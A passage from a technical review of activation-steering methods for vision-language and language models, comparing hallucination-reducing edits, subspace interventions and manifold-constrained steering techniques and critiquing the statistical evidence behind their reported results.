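The MESA paper concludes that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early rather than by selectively correcting them. Early stopping surely contributes to the lower CHAIR_s, since that metric favours short captions. But early stopping lowers CHAIR_i only if objects named late in a caption are hallucinated more often than those named early. One could test the paper's explanation by cutting the unsteered captions to the length of VTI's and recalculating both scores.

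Other results suggest that VTI does more than shorten text. On POPE, where answers are "yes" or "no" and length hardly matters, Liu and colleagues report that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%. *Revis* (2026) tested VTI with a limit of 64 tokens per caption, which leaves less room for differences in length, and CHAIR_s still fell from 14.0 to 9.0. But VTI also lowered the score on MM-Vet, the paper's test of general reasoning, from 70.18 to 56.38. A method that matched VTI on CHAIR without this loss would be much more useful.

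The POPE results in the MESA paper include an even closer match. For LLaVA-1.5 on photographs from the GQA dataset, with absent objects chosen at random, VTI has an F1 of 88.02 and Nullu 88.00, but their errors differ. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, calculated from the reported accuracy and recall. Each method's recall is identical in all three settings, so the present objects appear to be the same.

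| LLaVA-1.5 on GQA | Present objects | Absent, random | Absent, popular | Absent, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 94.3% | 24.4% | 47.7% | 59.5% |
| Nullu | 90.2% | 14.8% | 34.9% | 46.0% |
| VTI | 85.5% | 8.7% | 22.0% | 28.8% |

On the 3,000 questions in the random setting, VTI missed about 71 more present objects than Nullu but wrongly affirmed about 91 fewer absent ones. Their F1 scores nearly match in that setting but differ in the adversarial setting, where VTI scores 79.78 and Nullu 76.37.

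Yet the same mechanism could produce these different errors. Both methods make the model say "yes" less often, and VTI does so more strongly. The results could look much like this if both only raised the evidence the model needs before it says "yes", but by different amounts. A fairer comparison would weaken VTI until it affirmed 90.2% of the present objects, as Nullu does. If VTI still affirmed fewer absent objects than Nullu, a difference in strictness alone would not explain the gap.

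The end-of-text margin comes from the final logits, and word frequencies come from the finished captions, so neither shows which attention heads or feed-forward networks carry the effect of an edit. The MESA paper attributes the side effects to steering vectors that mix hallucination with other changes, because random disturbances of the image affect both. That explanation fits only the visual half of VTI, because the textual half and Nullu both use pairs of captions. Since they share this approach, they may even steer along similar directions, VTI by adding a vector and Nullu by removing a projection. Comparing VTI's text vector with Nullu's V at the same layer would show how much they overlap.

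### Two constructions that produce nearly the same edit

In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a different pair of interventions in this way. They showed four VLMs a screenshot of a computer program and asked which of four regions contained a certain item. Some prompts also included a sentence saying the item had been in one of the wrong regions on an earlier screen. Across 1,257 questions per model, these sentences overturned 4.1–33.5% of the answers that were correct without them, compared with 1.5–3.7% for irrelevant sentences. Of the answers overturned by the sentences about an earlier screen, 69–99% changed to the region named in the sentence.

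For each screenshot, the researchers recorded the activation at the last input token after the most confident misleading sentence and after an irrelevant one. The difference is

Δz = z_misled − z_irrelevant

They computed Δz for 400 screenshots, subtracted the average, and kept the 16 directions of greatest variation. P is the projection onto the subspace these directions span. For comparison, they fitted a second subspace after shuffling the pairs, so that each difference came from two unrelated screenshots. Q is the projection onto that subspace.

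The correctly paired subspace describes new examples better. On held-out screenshots, it captured 37–55% of the energy of Δz, depending on the model, compared with 27–45% for the shuffled one. A random subspace of the same size would capture about 0.4%. The shuffled subspace does so well because shuffling destroys only part of the information. If the rows of A and H are the centred activations in the two conditions, the directions of greatest variation in the correctly paired differences come from the matrix

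AᵀA + HᵀH − AᵀH − HᵀA

Shuffling leaves the first two terms unchanged and makes the last two zero on average. The shuffled subspace therefore mainly contains directions in which activations vary between screenshots within each condition. It still captures much of Δz, which suggests that the misleading sentence moves activations largely along these directions of ordinary variation.

The researchers then tried to undo the effect of the sentence with

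z′ = z_misled − 0.25PΔz

at each layer from 24 to 36, or with Q in place of P. They tested both edits on 66 cases in which the model was correct after the irrelevant sentence and chose the outdated region after the misleading one. The correctly paired subspace restored the right answer in 60 cases and the shuffled one in 59.

These similar scores have a geometric explanation. Both edits use the same Δz, from the correct pair of runs, and shuffling changes only the subspace they project it onto. Suppose P keeps the first two entries of an activation and Q keeps the first and third. The subspaces share one of their two directions, but if Δz = (3, 1, 1), then PΔz = (3, 1, 0) and QΔz = (3, 0, 1), so 90% of the second edit's energy lies in the first subspace. In the four models, the subspaces overlapped by 40–51% on average, but 66–85% of the shuffled edit's energy lay in the correctly paired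 subspace.

Gong and colleagues tested which part of the edit mattered by splitting QΔz into a component inside the correctly paired subspace and a component orthogonal to it. They rescaled each component to the length of PΔz and applied it alone. The table shows how many answers each edit restored.

| Model | Cases | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs | Shared part | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
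| InternVL3.5-8B | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 23 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Holo2-8B | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 8 |
| Total | 66 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 20 |

A random edit of the same length restored 7 answers. Most of the shuffled edit's success therefore comes from the part it shares with the other subspace. The shared part also raised the correct answer's lead over the outdated one by 6.93 logits on average, versus 0.97 for the orthogonal part. The orthogonal part's 20 restorations probably overstate its contribution to the original edit, because equalising the lengths made it about twice as long or more.

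Here, two methods fit their subspaces to different data but produced largely the same effective edit, so they probably do not work through two different mechanisms. The decomposition is better evidence about mechanism than the procedures or the scores, but it does not trace the edits through later layers.

### What 66 cases can show

A difference of one case does not prove that the two subspaces work equally well. Their equal totals in MiniCPM could come from different cases, and their totals in InternVL from mostly different ones. Given the counts, the two edits could disagree on as few as 1 or as many as 13 of the 66 cases, so the standard error of the difference between their success rates could be as high as 5.5 percentage points.

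The results are also close to the maximum. Both subspaces restored every case in Qwen and Holo, so the results for these models cannot show whether one works better. A weaker edit might show a difference, but the researchers compared the subspaces at only one strength. They limit their conclusions to these cases and settings.

The contrast between the shared and orthogonal parts is much larger, and it goes in the same direction in all four models. It is least clear in InternVL, where the shared part restored 6 of 11 answers and the orthogonal part restored 3. Even there, the orthogonal part left the other 8 answers on the outdated region, while the shared part left none. The shared part moved its other 5 answers to different wrong regions, so removing the sentence's influence is not always enough to recover the correct answer.

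The edits need a second run on the same screenshot with an irrelevant sentence, so they are useful for diagnosis but not for correcting a deployed model. They may also move activations too far, because the residual stream carries each edit forward and 13 edits of a quarter of the projected difference could add up to more than the whole difference. Whether they exceed it depends on how the code updates Δz after the first edit and how later layers respond. Gong and colleagues do not report how far the edited activations lie from natural ones.

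### Steering towards the colour in the picture

A VLM shown a blue banana may still call it yellow. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tests this conflict between image and prior knowledge on 493 images of objects in unusual colours. Simple classifiers could detect the altered colour from early activations about equally well whether or not the model named it. In nine models, replacing the activations at every token with those from a run on the normally coloured image changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's activations changed at most 1%. Image tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect in most models, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL.

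The researchers therefore steered all tokens. They built the edits from 200 examples and tested them on 293 others. The linear method adds the difference between the average activations for altered and ordinary pictures. The SAE method strengthens 50 "visual" features that are more active for altered pictures and weakens 50 "prior" features that are more active for ordinary ones.

| Model | Method | Layer | Gain in points | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong |
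|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Linear | 12 | 1.4 | 6 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SAE | 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | Linear | 3 | 3.4 | 16 | 6 |
| InternVL2 | SAE | 3 | 3.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | Linear | 6 | 3.4 | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | SAE | 3 | 2.0 | 8 | 2 |

InternVL2 is the best comparison because both methods edit the same layer. The gains of 3.4 and 3.8 points are net improvements of 10 and 11 answers, so the scores differ by one question. The linear method changed the correctness of 22 answers and the SAE method 17. Their results must differ on at least 5 questions and could differ on up to 39, depending on how much the two sets of changed answers overlap. Publishing the results for each question would show the exact number.

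The paper concludes that the SAE method is more precise in early layers, but 6 harmed answers against 3 is too small a difference to support that claim. In Qwen2-VL the order is reversed, with 1 against 2. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers report the best of five layers for each method and model and describe no separate set of images for choosing the layer and strength. They had 6 nonzero strengths to try for the linear method and 24 combinations for the SAE method, which gives the SAE method more opportunities to do well by chance.

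### How different the two edits are

The paper attributes the SAE method's advantage to its use of 50 independent feature directions instead of a single push. But the method combines these directions into one vector. It first averages the activations over all tokens and passes the average through the SAE. If zⱼ is the amount of feature j in that average and dⱼ is its direction, the edit is

δ = α_v Σ dⱼ (visual features) − Σ min(α_p, zⱼ) dⱼ (prior features)

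where α_v and α_p set the strengths. The method then adds the same δ to every token. The first sum is constant. The second depends on the picture only because a feature cannot fall below zero.

Suppose there is one visual feature with direction (1, 0), one prior feature with direction (0, 1), and α_v = α_p = 2. The SAE method's edit is (2, −2) if the picture contains 5 units of the prior feature, but (2, −0.5) if it contains only 0.5 units. The linear method would add the same vector in both cases. The SAE method can avoid removing more of a prior feature than is present, which might explain why it harmed fewer answers in InternVL2. The difference could instead be due to chance, or to the two methods' edits having different directions or lengths.

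The SAE may also contain little information that the linear method lacks. It has four times as many features as an activation has entries, but the researchers trained it on the same averaged activations they used to compute the linear vector. Two pictures for each of 200 examples would give only about 400 vectors, and the SAE's features may largely reflect the contrast between altered and ordinary pictures in this small set.

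Gong and colleagues' decomposition could test this directly. One would split the SAE edit into a part parallel to the linear vector and a part perpendicular to it, scale both to the same length, and apply each alone. If the parallel part kept most of the gain and the perpendicular part had little effect, the two methods would be nearly the same intervention, as with the correct and shuffled subspaces. If both parts worked, one could look for differences in the later computation.

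Ordinary pictures would provide another test. Both methods push activations towards those of altered pictures and away from those of ordinary ones, but the steering results cover only altered pictures. An edit that helps the model use visible colour should leave its answer for a yellow banana unchanged, whereas one that only weakens the usual answer might make the model name the wrong colour. Two methods with equal gains on blue bananas could therefore differ on yellow ones.

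### The same answer with different activations

VLMs can also give the same answer from different internal states without steering. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, padded, scaled and rotated images or placed text on them. They compared final-layer activations for the original and changed images, mainly in Qwen3-VL 2B on SEEDBench multiple-choice questions.

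Each change flipped the answer in 7.9% of cases on average, and 37.6% of images had at least one change that did so. Small geometric changes moved the activations little. At the last token of a multiple-choice prompt, the cosine similarity between activations for the original and shifted images was 0.995, and added text such as "Answer is X" lowered it to 0.918.

The drift was larger when the model generated answers freely. Added text then moved the average activation of the answer tokens by 78% of the typical distance between unrelated images, while the geometric changes moved it by less than 10%. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the generated words could explain part of this, so they base their main conclusions about drift on activations before the answer and on answers restricted to the given options.

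These results make it plausible that two steered runs could also give the same answer from different activations, but they are weaker evidence about steering than a direct comparison of two edits. Wani and colleagues changed the picture, so the model computed every activation from a real input, unlike under steering. Some drift is also expected, because a model that reads text added to the picture should represent it, even if it then ignores the text and gives the same answer.

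The main averages also do not separate cases in which the answer stayed the same from those in which it changed. The average drift for added text includes the 19.2% of answers that it flipped. Even when the answer stays the same, drift does not necessarily mean that the mechanism changed, because the new information may lie in directions that do not affect the choice between the options. Wani and colleagues describe their work as diagnostic, not mechanistic.

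Their measurements could still give steering experiments a useful scale. If an edit moves the last-token activation no further than a small shift of the image does, its size is unremarkable at that layer. Researchers could use the same scale to compare two interventions with matching scores, measuring how far each moves the final activation on questions where both give the same answer. A large difference would be a reason to examine the layers in between with the tests that remove and restore individual components.

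## Methods that keep edits near the manifold

Several steering methods try to prevent off-manifold activations by limiting where an edit can move an activation. Papers on these methods tend to switch between three claims: that the edited activation is closer to natural ones, that the model's output is better, and that the model reaches its answer through its natural mechanism. Each claim needs its own test, but most of the experiments test the output. Only one of the studies below steers a VLM that answers in text.

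### Following a curve

Suppose natural activations lie on a circle of radius 10 around the origin, and an experimenter wants to move an activation from (10, 0) to the opposite point, (−10, 0). The straight route adds a fraction t of the vector (−20, 0), while the curved route rotates the activation through the same fraction of a half-turn.

| Fraction t | Straight route | Distance from circle | Curved route | Distance from circle |
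|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 0 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (5, 0) | 5 | (7.07, 7.07) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 10 | (0, 10) | 0 |
| 0.75 | (−5, 0) | 5 | (−7.07, 7.07) | 0 |
| 1 | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−10, 0) | 0 |

The straight route passes through the empty centre, but both routes end at the same natural point. The curve therefore matters if the experimenter stops partway or adds the same vector to a different activation. For example, adding (−20, 0) to (0, 10) gives (−20, 10), which is 12.4 outside the circle.

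*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* applies this idea to Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. The researchers asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components. They averaged the activations that shared a correct answer and fitted a smooth curve s through the seven averages. Each point on the curve has a coordinate u, its position along the curve. The two ways of moving from h₀ to h₁ are then

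straight: h′ = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: h′ = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of the endpoints.

Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight paths, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities were from those of the unedited model, added up over the whole path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on curved paths and 0.93 on straight ones. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the total was on average 2.8 times as large on straight paths as on curved ones.

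This is good evidence that the curved path gives more natural output at intermediate points, but the path has no advantage for an experimenter who only wants to change "Monday" to "Thursday", since both paths end at the same average. The curved edits are close to natural activations only in that they lie on the fitted curve, which passes through averages. Individual activations may lie some way from it.

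In a reverse test, the researchers searched for activations that would make the output follow the natural sequence of probabilities, without using the fitted curve. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for straight lines. Later layers therefore seem to respond to position along the curve. However, the search covered only 32 principal components of natural activations, so it could not have found a dormant pathway in a direction where natural activations hardly vary. The test was also run at layer 28 of 32, which leaves little later computation to examine.

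The same study also examines a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car climbs out of a valley. On the straight path between two car positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, while on the curved path the car moved smoothly up the hill. These frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between distances in activation and behaviour for this network, because the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from distances between activations, which built in some agreement.

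Fitting such a curve requires knowing that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and traits such as honesty have no such list of steps. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, instead use kernel PCA, which finds the main directions of variation among products of an activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 100 at every point, so the curved shape becomes a flat condition on the squares. At each generated token, the method takes three steps:

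1. Convert the activation to kernel-PCA coordinates and back, and record the residual, the part that this conversion loses.
2. In the new coordinates, add α times the direction from one class mean to the other.
3. Convert the result back to an activation, which is possible only approximately, and add the residual.

A straight step in the kernel PCA coordinates follows a curve in activation space. Adding back the residual preserves information that kernel PCA missed, but the residual keeps its original direction even where the surface has curved away. For example, suppose the surface is a circle of radius 10 centered at the origin. An activation at (11, 0) has a residual of (1, 0). Moving a quarter-turn around the circle and adding that residual gives (1, 10), whereas a natural counterpart might be at (0, 11).

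Raval and colleagues tested how close steered points stay to natural ones on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. On the most strongly curved spheres, their method left points about a third as far from their natural neighbours as linear steering did. For language models, they estimate how curved the activations are from the ratio of distance along a learned surface to straight-line distance. But they measure the straight line in the compressed coordinates of the network that learned the surface. If that network tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even on a flat surface, so a high ratio is weak evidence of curvature.

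The effects on output were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about four traits in two small text-only models, Raval and colleagues' method had a larger effect than linear steering in 7 of 8 comparisons. In Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. In free text, it had the larger effect in only 3 of 8 comparisons, and it raised rudeness in the same Llama model by 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 86 for linear steering. These figures measure how strongly steering changed the target trait, not side effects, and reducing side effects is the main reason to keep edits on the manifold.

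### Correcting an edit

Another approach starts with an ordinary edit and removes or repairs its off-manifold part. In MANCE, Avitan and colleagues do this while erasing a concept such as gender from activations. Each round of the method works as follows:

1. Use a probe that predicts the concept, retrained every eight rounds, to find the direction in which a change to the activation affects the prediction most.
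2. Project this direction onto those in which the nearest natural activations vary, give more weight to directions with more variation, and scale the result to length one. Call it û.
3. Subtract some of the activation's component along û, h′ = h − λ(h·û)û, with λ chosen so that the activation moves no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

Suppose the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) but the neighbours vary only along the first axis. Then û = (1, 0), and if each round can move an activation by at most 0.5, an activation at (4, 2) goes to (3.5, 2) in one round. Many rounds could still move an activation far.

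The test covered three concepts in each of 13 language models and, in the image encoder CLIP, 40 face attributes in CelebA photographs, such as "wearing lipstick". After erasure, a new nonlinear probe measured how much of the concept could still be recovered, and other probes checked whether control concepts were still readable. The strongest version of MANCE first removes simple statistical traces of the concept without any manifold constraint. In the language models, it reduced the probe's accuracy to between 0 and 1.6 points above guessing, depending on how much damage to the control concepts was allowed. The unconstrained version left accuracy 5.7 to 10.0 points above guessing and exceeded the damage limit in more settings.

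In this comparison, the unconstrained version drops both the projection and the limit on movement. It uses λ = 29.31 for every activation, the average from the constrained version, but using an average λ does not preserve the sizes of the edits. If two activations have components of 0.01 and 1 along û, and each may move by 0.5, their values of λ are 50 and 0.5, with an average of 25.25. Using that average in the same formula would move them by 0.25 and 25.25. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from very long steps rather than their direction.

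In CLIP, the hardest tests required preserving the five attributes most correlated with the erased one. With at most 3 points of damage, MANCE succeeded on 34 of 40 attributes and the strongest competing method on 15. Each test used 300 photographs, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, and the researchers used the test results to choose the best round for each iterative method. Sampling error and this selection could not easily explain a gap of 19 attributes. However, all the outcomes are probe accuracies, so they show what a classifier can read from the edited activations but not how a model would behave if it had to continue from them.

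Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, replace local flat patches with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of text-only Llama models. During training, the network sees a natural activation z₀ mixed with random noise ε,

z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To repair a steered activation, the researchers mix it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5) and let the network remove the noise in 20 small steps.

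Suppose steering sets a single activation value to z₀ = 4 and the noise is 1, so their equal mixture is 2.5. A network given both the mixture and the noise could predict 1 − 4 = −3 and recover 2.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. The real network receives only the mixture and predicts the most plausible direction for natural activations. If natural values rarely exceed 3, the result will usually be below 4. Adding more noise lets the network correct the edit more but also destroys more of the original information.

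The researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along 500 randomly chosen SAE directions at various strengths and had a language model judge the output. Repairing the activations gave better combinations of concept strength and fluency than SAE steering alone. Both measures are needed because a repair that merely weakened the steering would raise fluency at the expense of the concept. The method also improved steering towards personality traits, although some of the gains were at strengths where the text was already poor. For an "evil" persona, text steered at strength 3 with repair scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, the same as text steered at strength 2 without repair.

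With a smaller Llama model, training the diffusion model with more computation improved steering further. The steering vector and the repair procedure stayed the same, so this is perhaps the best evidence that modeling natural activations accurately helps. The benefit appeared mainly when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

The evidence on closeness is less direct. Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from noise and compared them with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the means and covariances of the two sets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. By this measure, the generated activations were closer to real ones than the reconstructions were, but still distinguishable from them. Like Mahalanobis distance, the Fréchet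 distance would not detect an empty centre. A more important limitation is that these activations came from noise, not from steering, so the figures do not establish how natural a repaired activation is.

Applying the repair to unedited activations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction error on ordinary text by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE. The repair also processes each token separately, so in a VLM it would miss unnatural combinations of visual tokens.

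### Aiming at recorded activations

An edit can also take its target from activations the model has produced. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane et al., 2026) does this for robot control, in the action expert that turns a VLM's representations into movements. To slow a robot down, the method collects activations that accompany the robot's fastest and slowest movements and computes an optimal transport map, which matches the two sets with the smallest total squared distance.

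A constant vector moves a cloud of activations without changing its shape. Suppose fast movements give the values −1, 0 and 1, and slow ones give 7, 10 and 13. Adding the difference in means, 10, to the fast values gives 9, 10 and 11, which have the right mean but too little spread. The transport map instead sends −1 to 7, 0 to 10 and 1 to 13.

During a run, a classifier checks whether the activation h belongs to a fast movement. If so, the method finds the nearest recorded fast activation, looks up its slow counterpart T, and applies

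h′ = (1 − α)h + αT

With the default of α = 0.5, the three values above end up at 3, 5 and 7. The first two lie between the clouds, where natural activations may or may not occur. If the activations lay on a circle, the same formula could move one into the empty centre, so the default setting loses the guarantee that the target distribution was meant to provide.

The researchers chose partial transport because full transport made the robots fail more often. In the model π₀.₅, success began to fall once α exceeded 0.5, probably because T came from another moment, when the arm and objects were in other places. T is natural for a slow movement but may not suit the current scene. Staying close to a general target distribution is therefore a poor goal if the reference set ignores the situation.

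DiMaS changed speed in the intended direction in both robot models, while difference-in-means vectors and changes to the written instruction had unreliable effects. On ten longer tasks, slowing the robot lowered its success rate from 96% to 90%. The comparison with difference-in-means is not quite fair, because the researchers added that vector to the VLM and applied DiMaS to the action expert, where speed is easier to detect. Another baseline, which chooses its direction by regression, failed in both places, so location alone probably does not explain the difference. To explain the failures, Khayatan and colleagues plot activations in two dimensions and show that a constant shift does not turn one cloud into the other. They do not plot the activations after DiMaS, so the figure is stronger evidence for the criticism of linear steering than for the claim that DiMaS matches the target.

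MAST (Medoid-Anchored Subspace Steering) is the method with results from VLMs that answer in text. For each example question, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) run the model once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The difference between the two runs' average activations over the answer tokens gives the example's steering vector. They also record the activation just before the answer and use it to sort each task's examples into five clusters, each represented by its medoid, the example closest to the others. For a new question, the method finds the three medoids with the most similar pre-answer activations to the question's own, combines their steering vectors according to similarity, and adds the result at one layer. It also smooths each vector using the main directions of variation in its cluster, but the researchers attribute most of the gain to choosing vectors by similarity.

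The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5 7B on the four tasks of CV-Bench.

| Intervention | Relation | Count | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Random vector, matched length | 59.4 | 49.5 | 27.1 | 73.3 |
| Difference-in-means | 56.2 | 46.7 | 22.9 | 73.1 |
| MAST | 79.0 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 99.6 |

In Qwen2-VL 7B, the average rose from 77.4% to 80.8%. The gains in LLaVA are large, and the random vector rules out length as the explanation, but some of the scores are strange. Distance questions in CV-Bench have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. LLaVA scores far below that without steering and remains below it with MAST, which suggests that it handles the answer format poorly or systematically favours the wrong option. The rise to 99.6% on depth could also come from a change in how the model answers. The benefit disappeared when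 Chen and colleagues built the vectors from contrasting instructions instead of right and wrong answers. Reassigning the option letters, as Gao and colleagues did with text-only models, would help to separate depth perception from answer habits.

The geometric explanation for why global steering fails is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues argue that the mean of all activations falls in an empty region between clusters, but steering adds an average difference to the current activation and does not move it to that mean. Their finding that steering vectors from different clusters are often nearly perpendicular is more relevant. The average of five perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.45, so a global average loses much of each local signal. Taking the vector from a real example avoids this loss, but adding the difference between two real activations to a third can still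 move it off the manifold. The main results do not measure how far the steered activations are from natural ones.

### Training the search to stay close

The counterfactual latent loss changes how DAS learns which subspace to swap, whereas the methods described so far change how an edit moves an activation. Training still rewards swaps that produce the intended answer, but it also penalises the distance between the edited activation and natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce. For example, if the swap should change a bus from red to blue, the natural activations come from runs on images of blue buses.

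The three-unit network from the dispute over interpretability illusions shows why the choice of target matters. The patch through the dormant unit, (3, 2, 1), is nearer to the line of natural activations than the patch through the normal unit, (1, 0, 5). But the natural activation for an output of 5 is (5, 0, 5), which is 4.0 from the normal patch and 4.9 from the dormant one. A penalty on distance from the intended state therefore correctly favours the normal patch here, while a penalty on distance from the manifold in general favours the dormant one.

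*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* tested the loss on DAS in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. The loss reduced the distance from natural activations, and the swaps produced the intended answers as accurately as before. The study therefore tests closeness directly and provides another case in which the score alone would not distinguish two interventions. In synthetic tasks, a version that penalises only the directions that carry the hypothesised variables improved results on unfamiliar inputs. The study does not establish which later components produced the answers, and Grant and colleagues describe the loss as an initial step rather than a final solution.

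### What closeness implies about mechanism

Edits that stay close to natural activations appeal to researchers who want to understand a model. In a VLM such as LLaVA-1.5, later layers receive the image and prompt only through the activations at the edited layer. If an edit made the activations at every token identical to those of some natural run, the rest of the model would compute the next token exactly as it did in that run. The edit could not activate a pathway that is inactive in natural runs, so a researcher could interpret the result without worrying about unnatural states.

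Actual edits match natural activations only approximately, and often at just a few tokens, so the guarantee does not apply to them. A hidden pathway can still be active, as Liu and Chen's in-range pathways illustrate.

The experiments on the methods above mostly do not test the natural-mechanism claim. The reverse search in Llama comes closest, but it excludes the directions where an unnatural route is most likely. Liu and Chen's work on an on-manifold penalty in GPT-2 provides more direct evidence, because the researchers planted the unnatural pathways and therefore knew which ones they were. The same kind of test would suit MAST and the diffusion repair.

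For engineers, the main expected benefit of these methods is fewer side effects. The diffusion results support this for fluency, and MANCE's control concepts support it for information in the activations. Each method still has to be tested to see whether staying near the manifold is the cause, because a smaller step, a gate that skips unnecessary edits or a better choice of examples can also reduce side effects without bringing activations any closer to the manifold.

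### When the constraint gets in the way

An estimate of the manifold depends on the inputs used to make it, which in a VLM could work against the purpose of steering. Suppose a VLM is given a picture of a blue banana and an edit strengthens the visible colour. If nearly all the bananas in the reference set were yellow, a repair step may pull the activation back towards yellow. The output would be fluent and the activation typical, but the answer would be wrong. A larger reference set with unusual pictures would help, though it would have to include the particular combinations that matter.

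Some goals also seem to require states that no natural input produces. A photograph of a face usually carries information about gender, so an activation from which nobody can recover gender may have no natural counterpart. A strict manifold constraint would also have ruled out two successful cases of strong steering. In Aparin and Gaintseva's text-only experiments, lengthening activations beyond their usual size preserved fluency better at high concept scores, and LENS successfully steered LLaVA's image tokens towards regions made up mostly of text tokens.

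Staying near the manifold is hardest to reconcile with causal experiments. If every banana in the data is yellow, a researcher who wants to know whether a VLM uses shape or colour to name the fruit has to change one and keep the other. The edited activation breaks the natural correlation between shape and colour, and projecting it back onto the manifold may restore that correlation and defeat the purpose of the experiment. New photographs of blue bananas would solve the problem by making the combination natural. Where no such input exists, the researcher has to accept an off-manifold activation and check how it affects the later layers.
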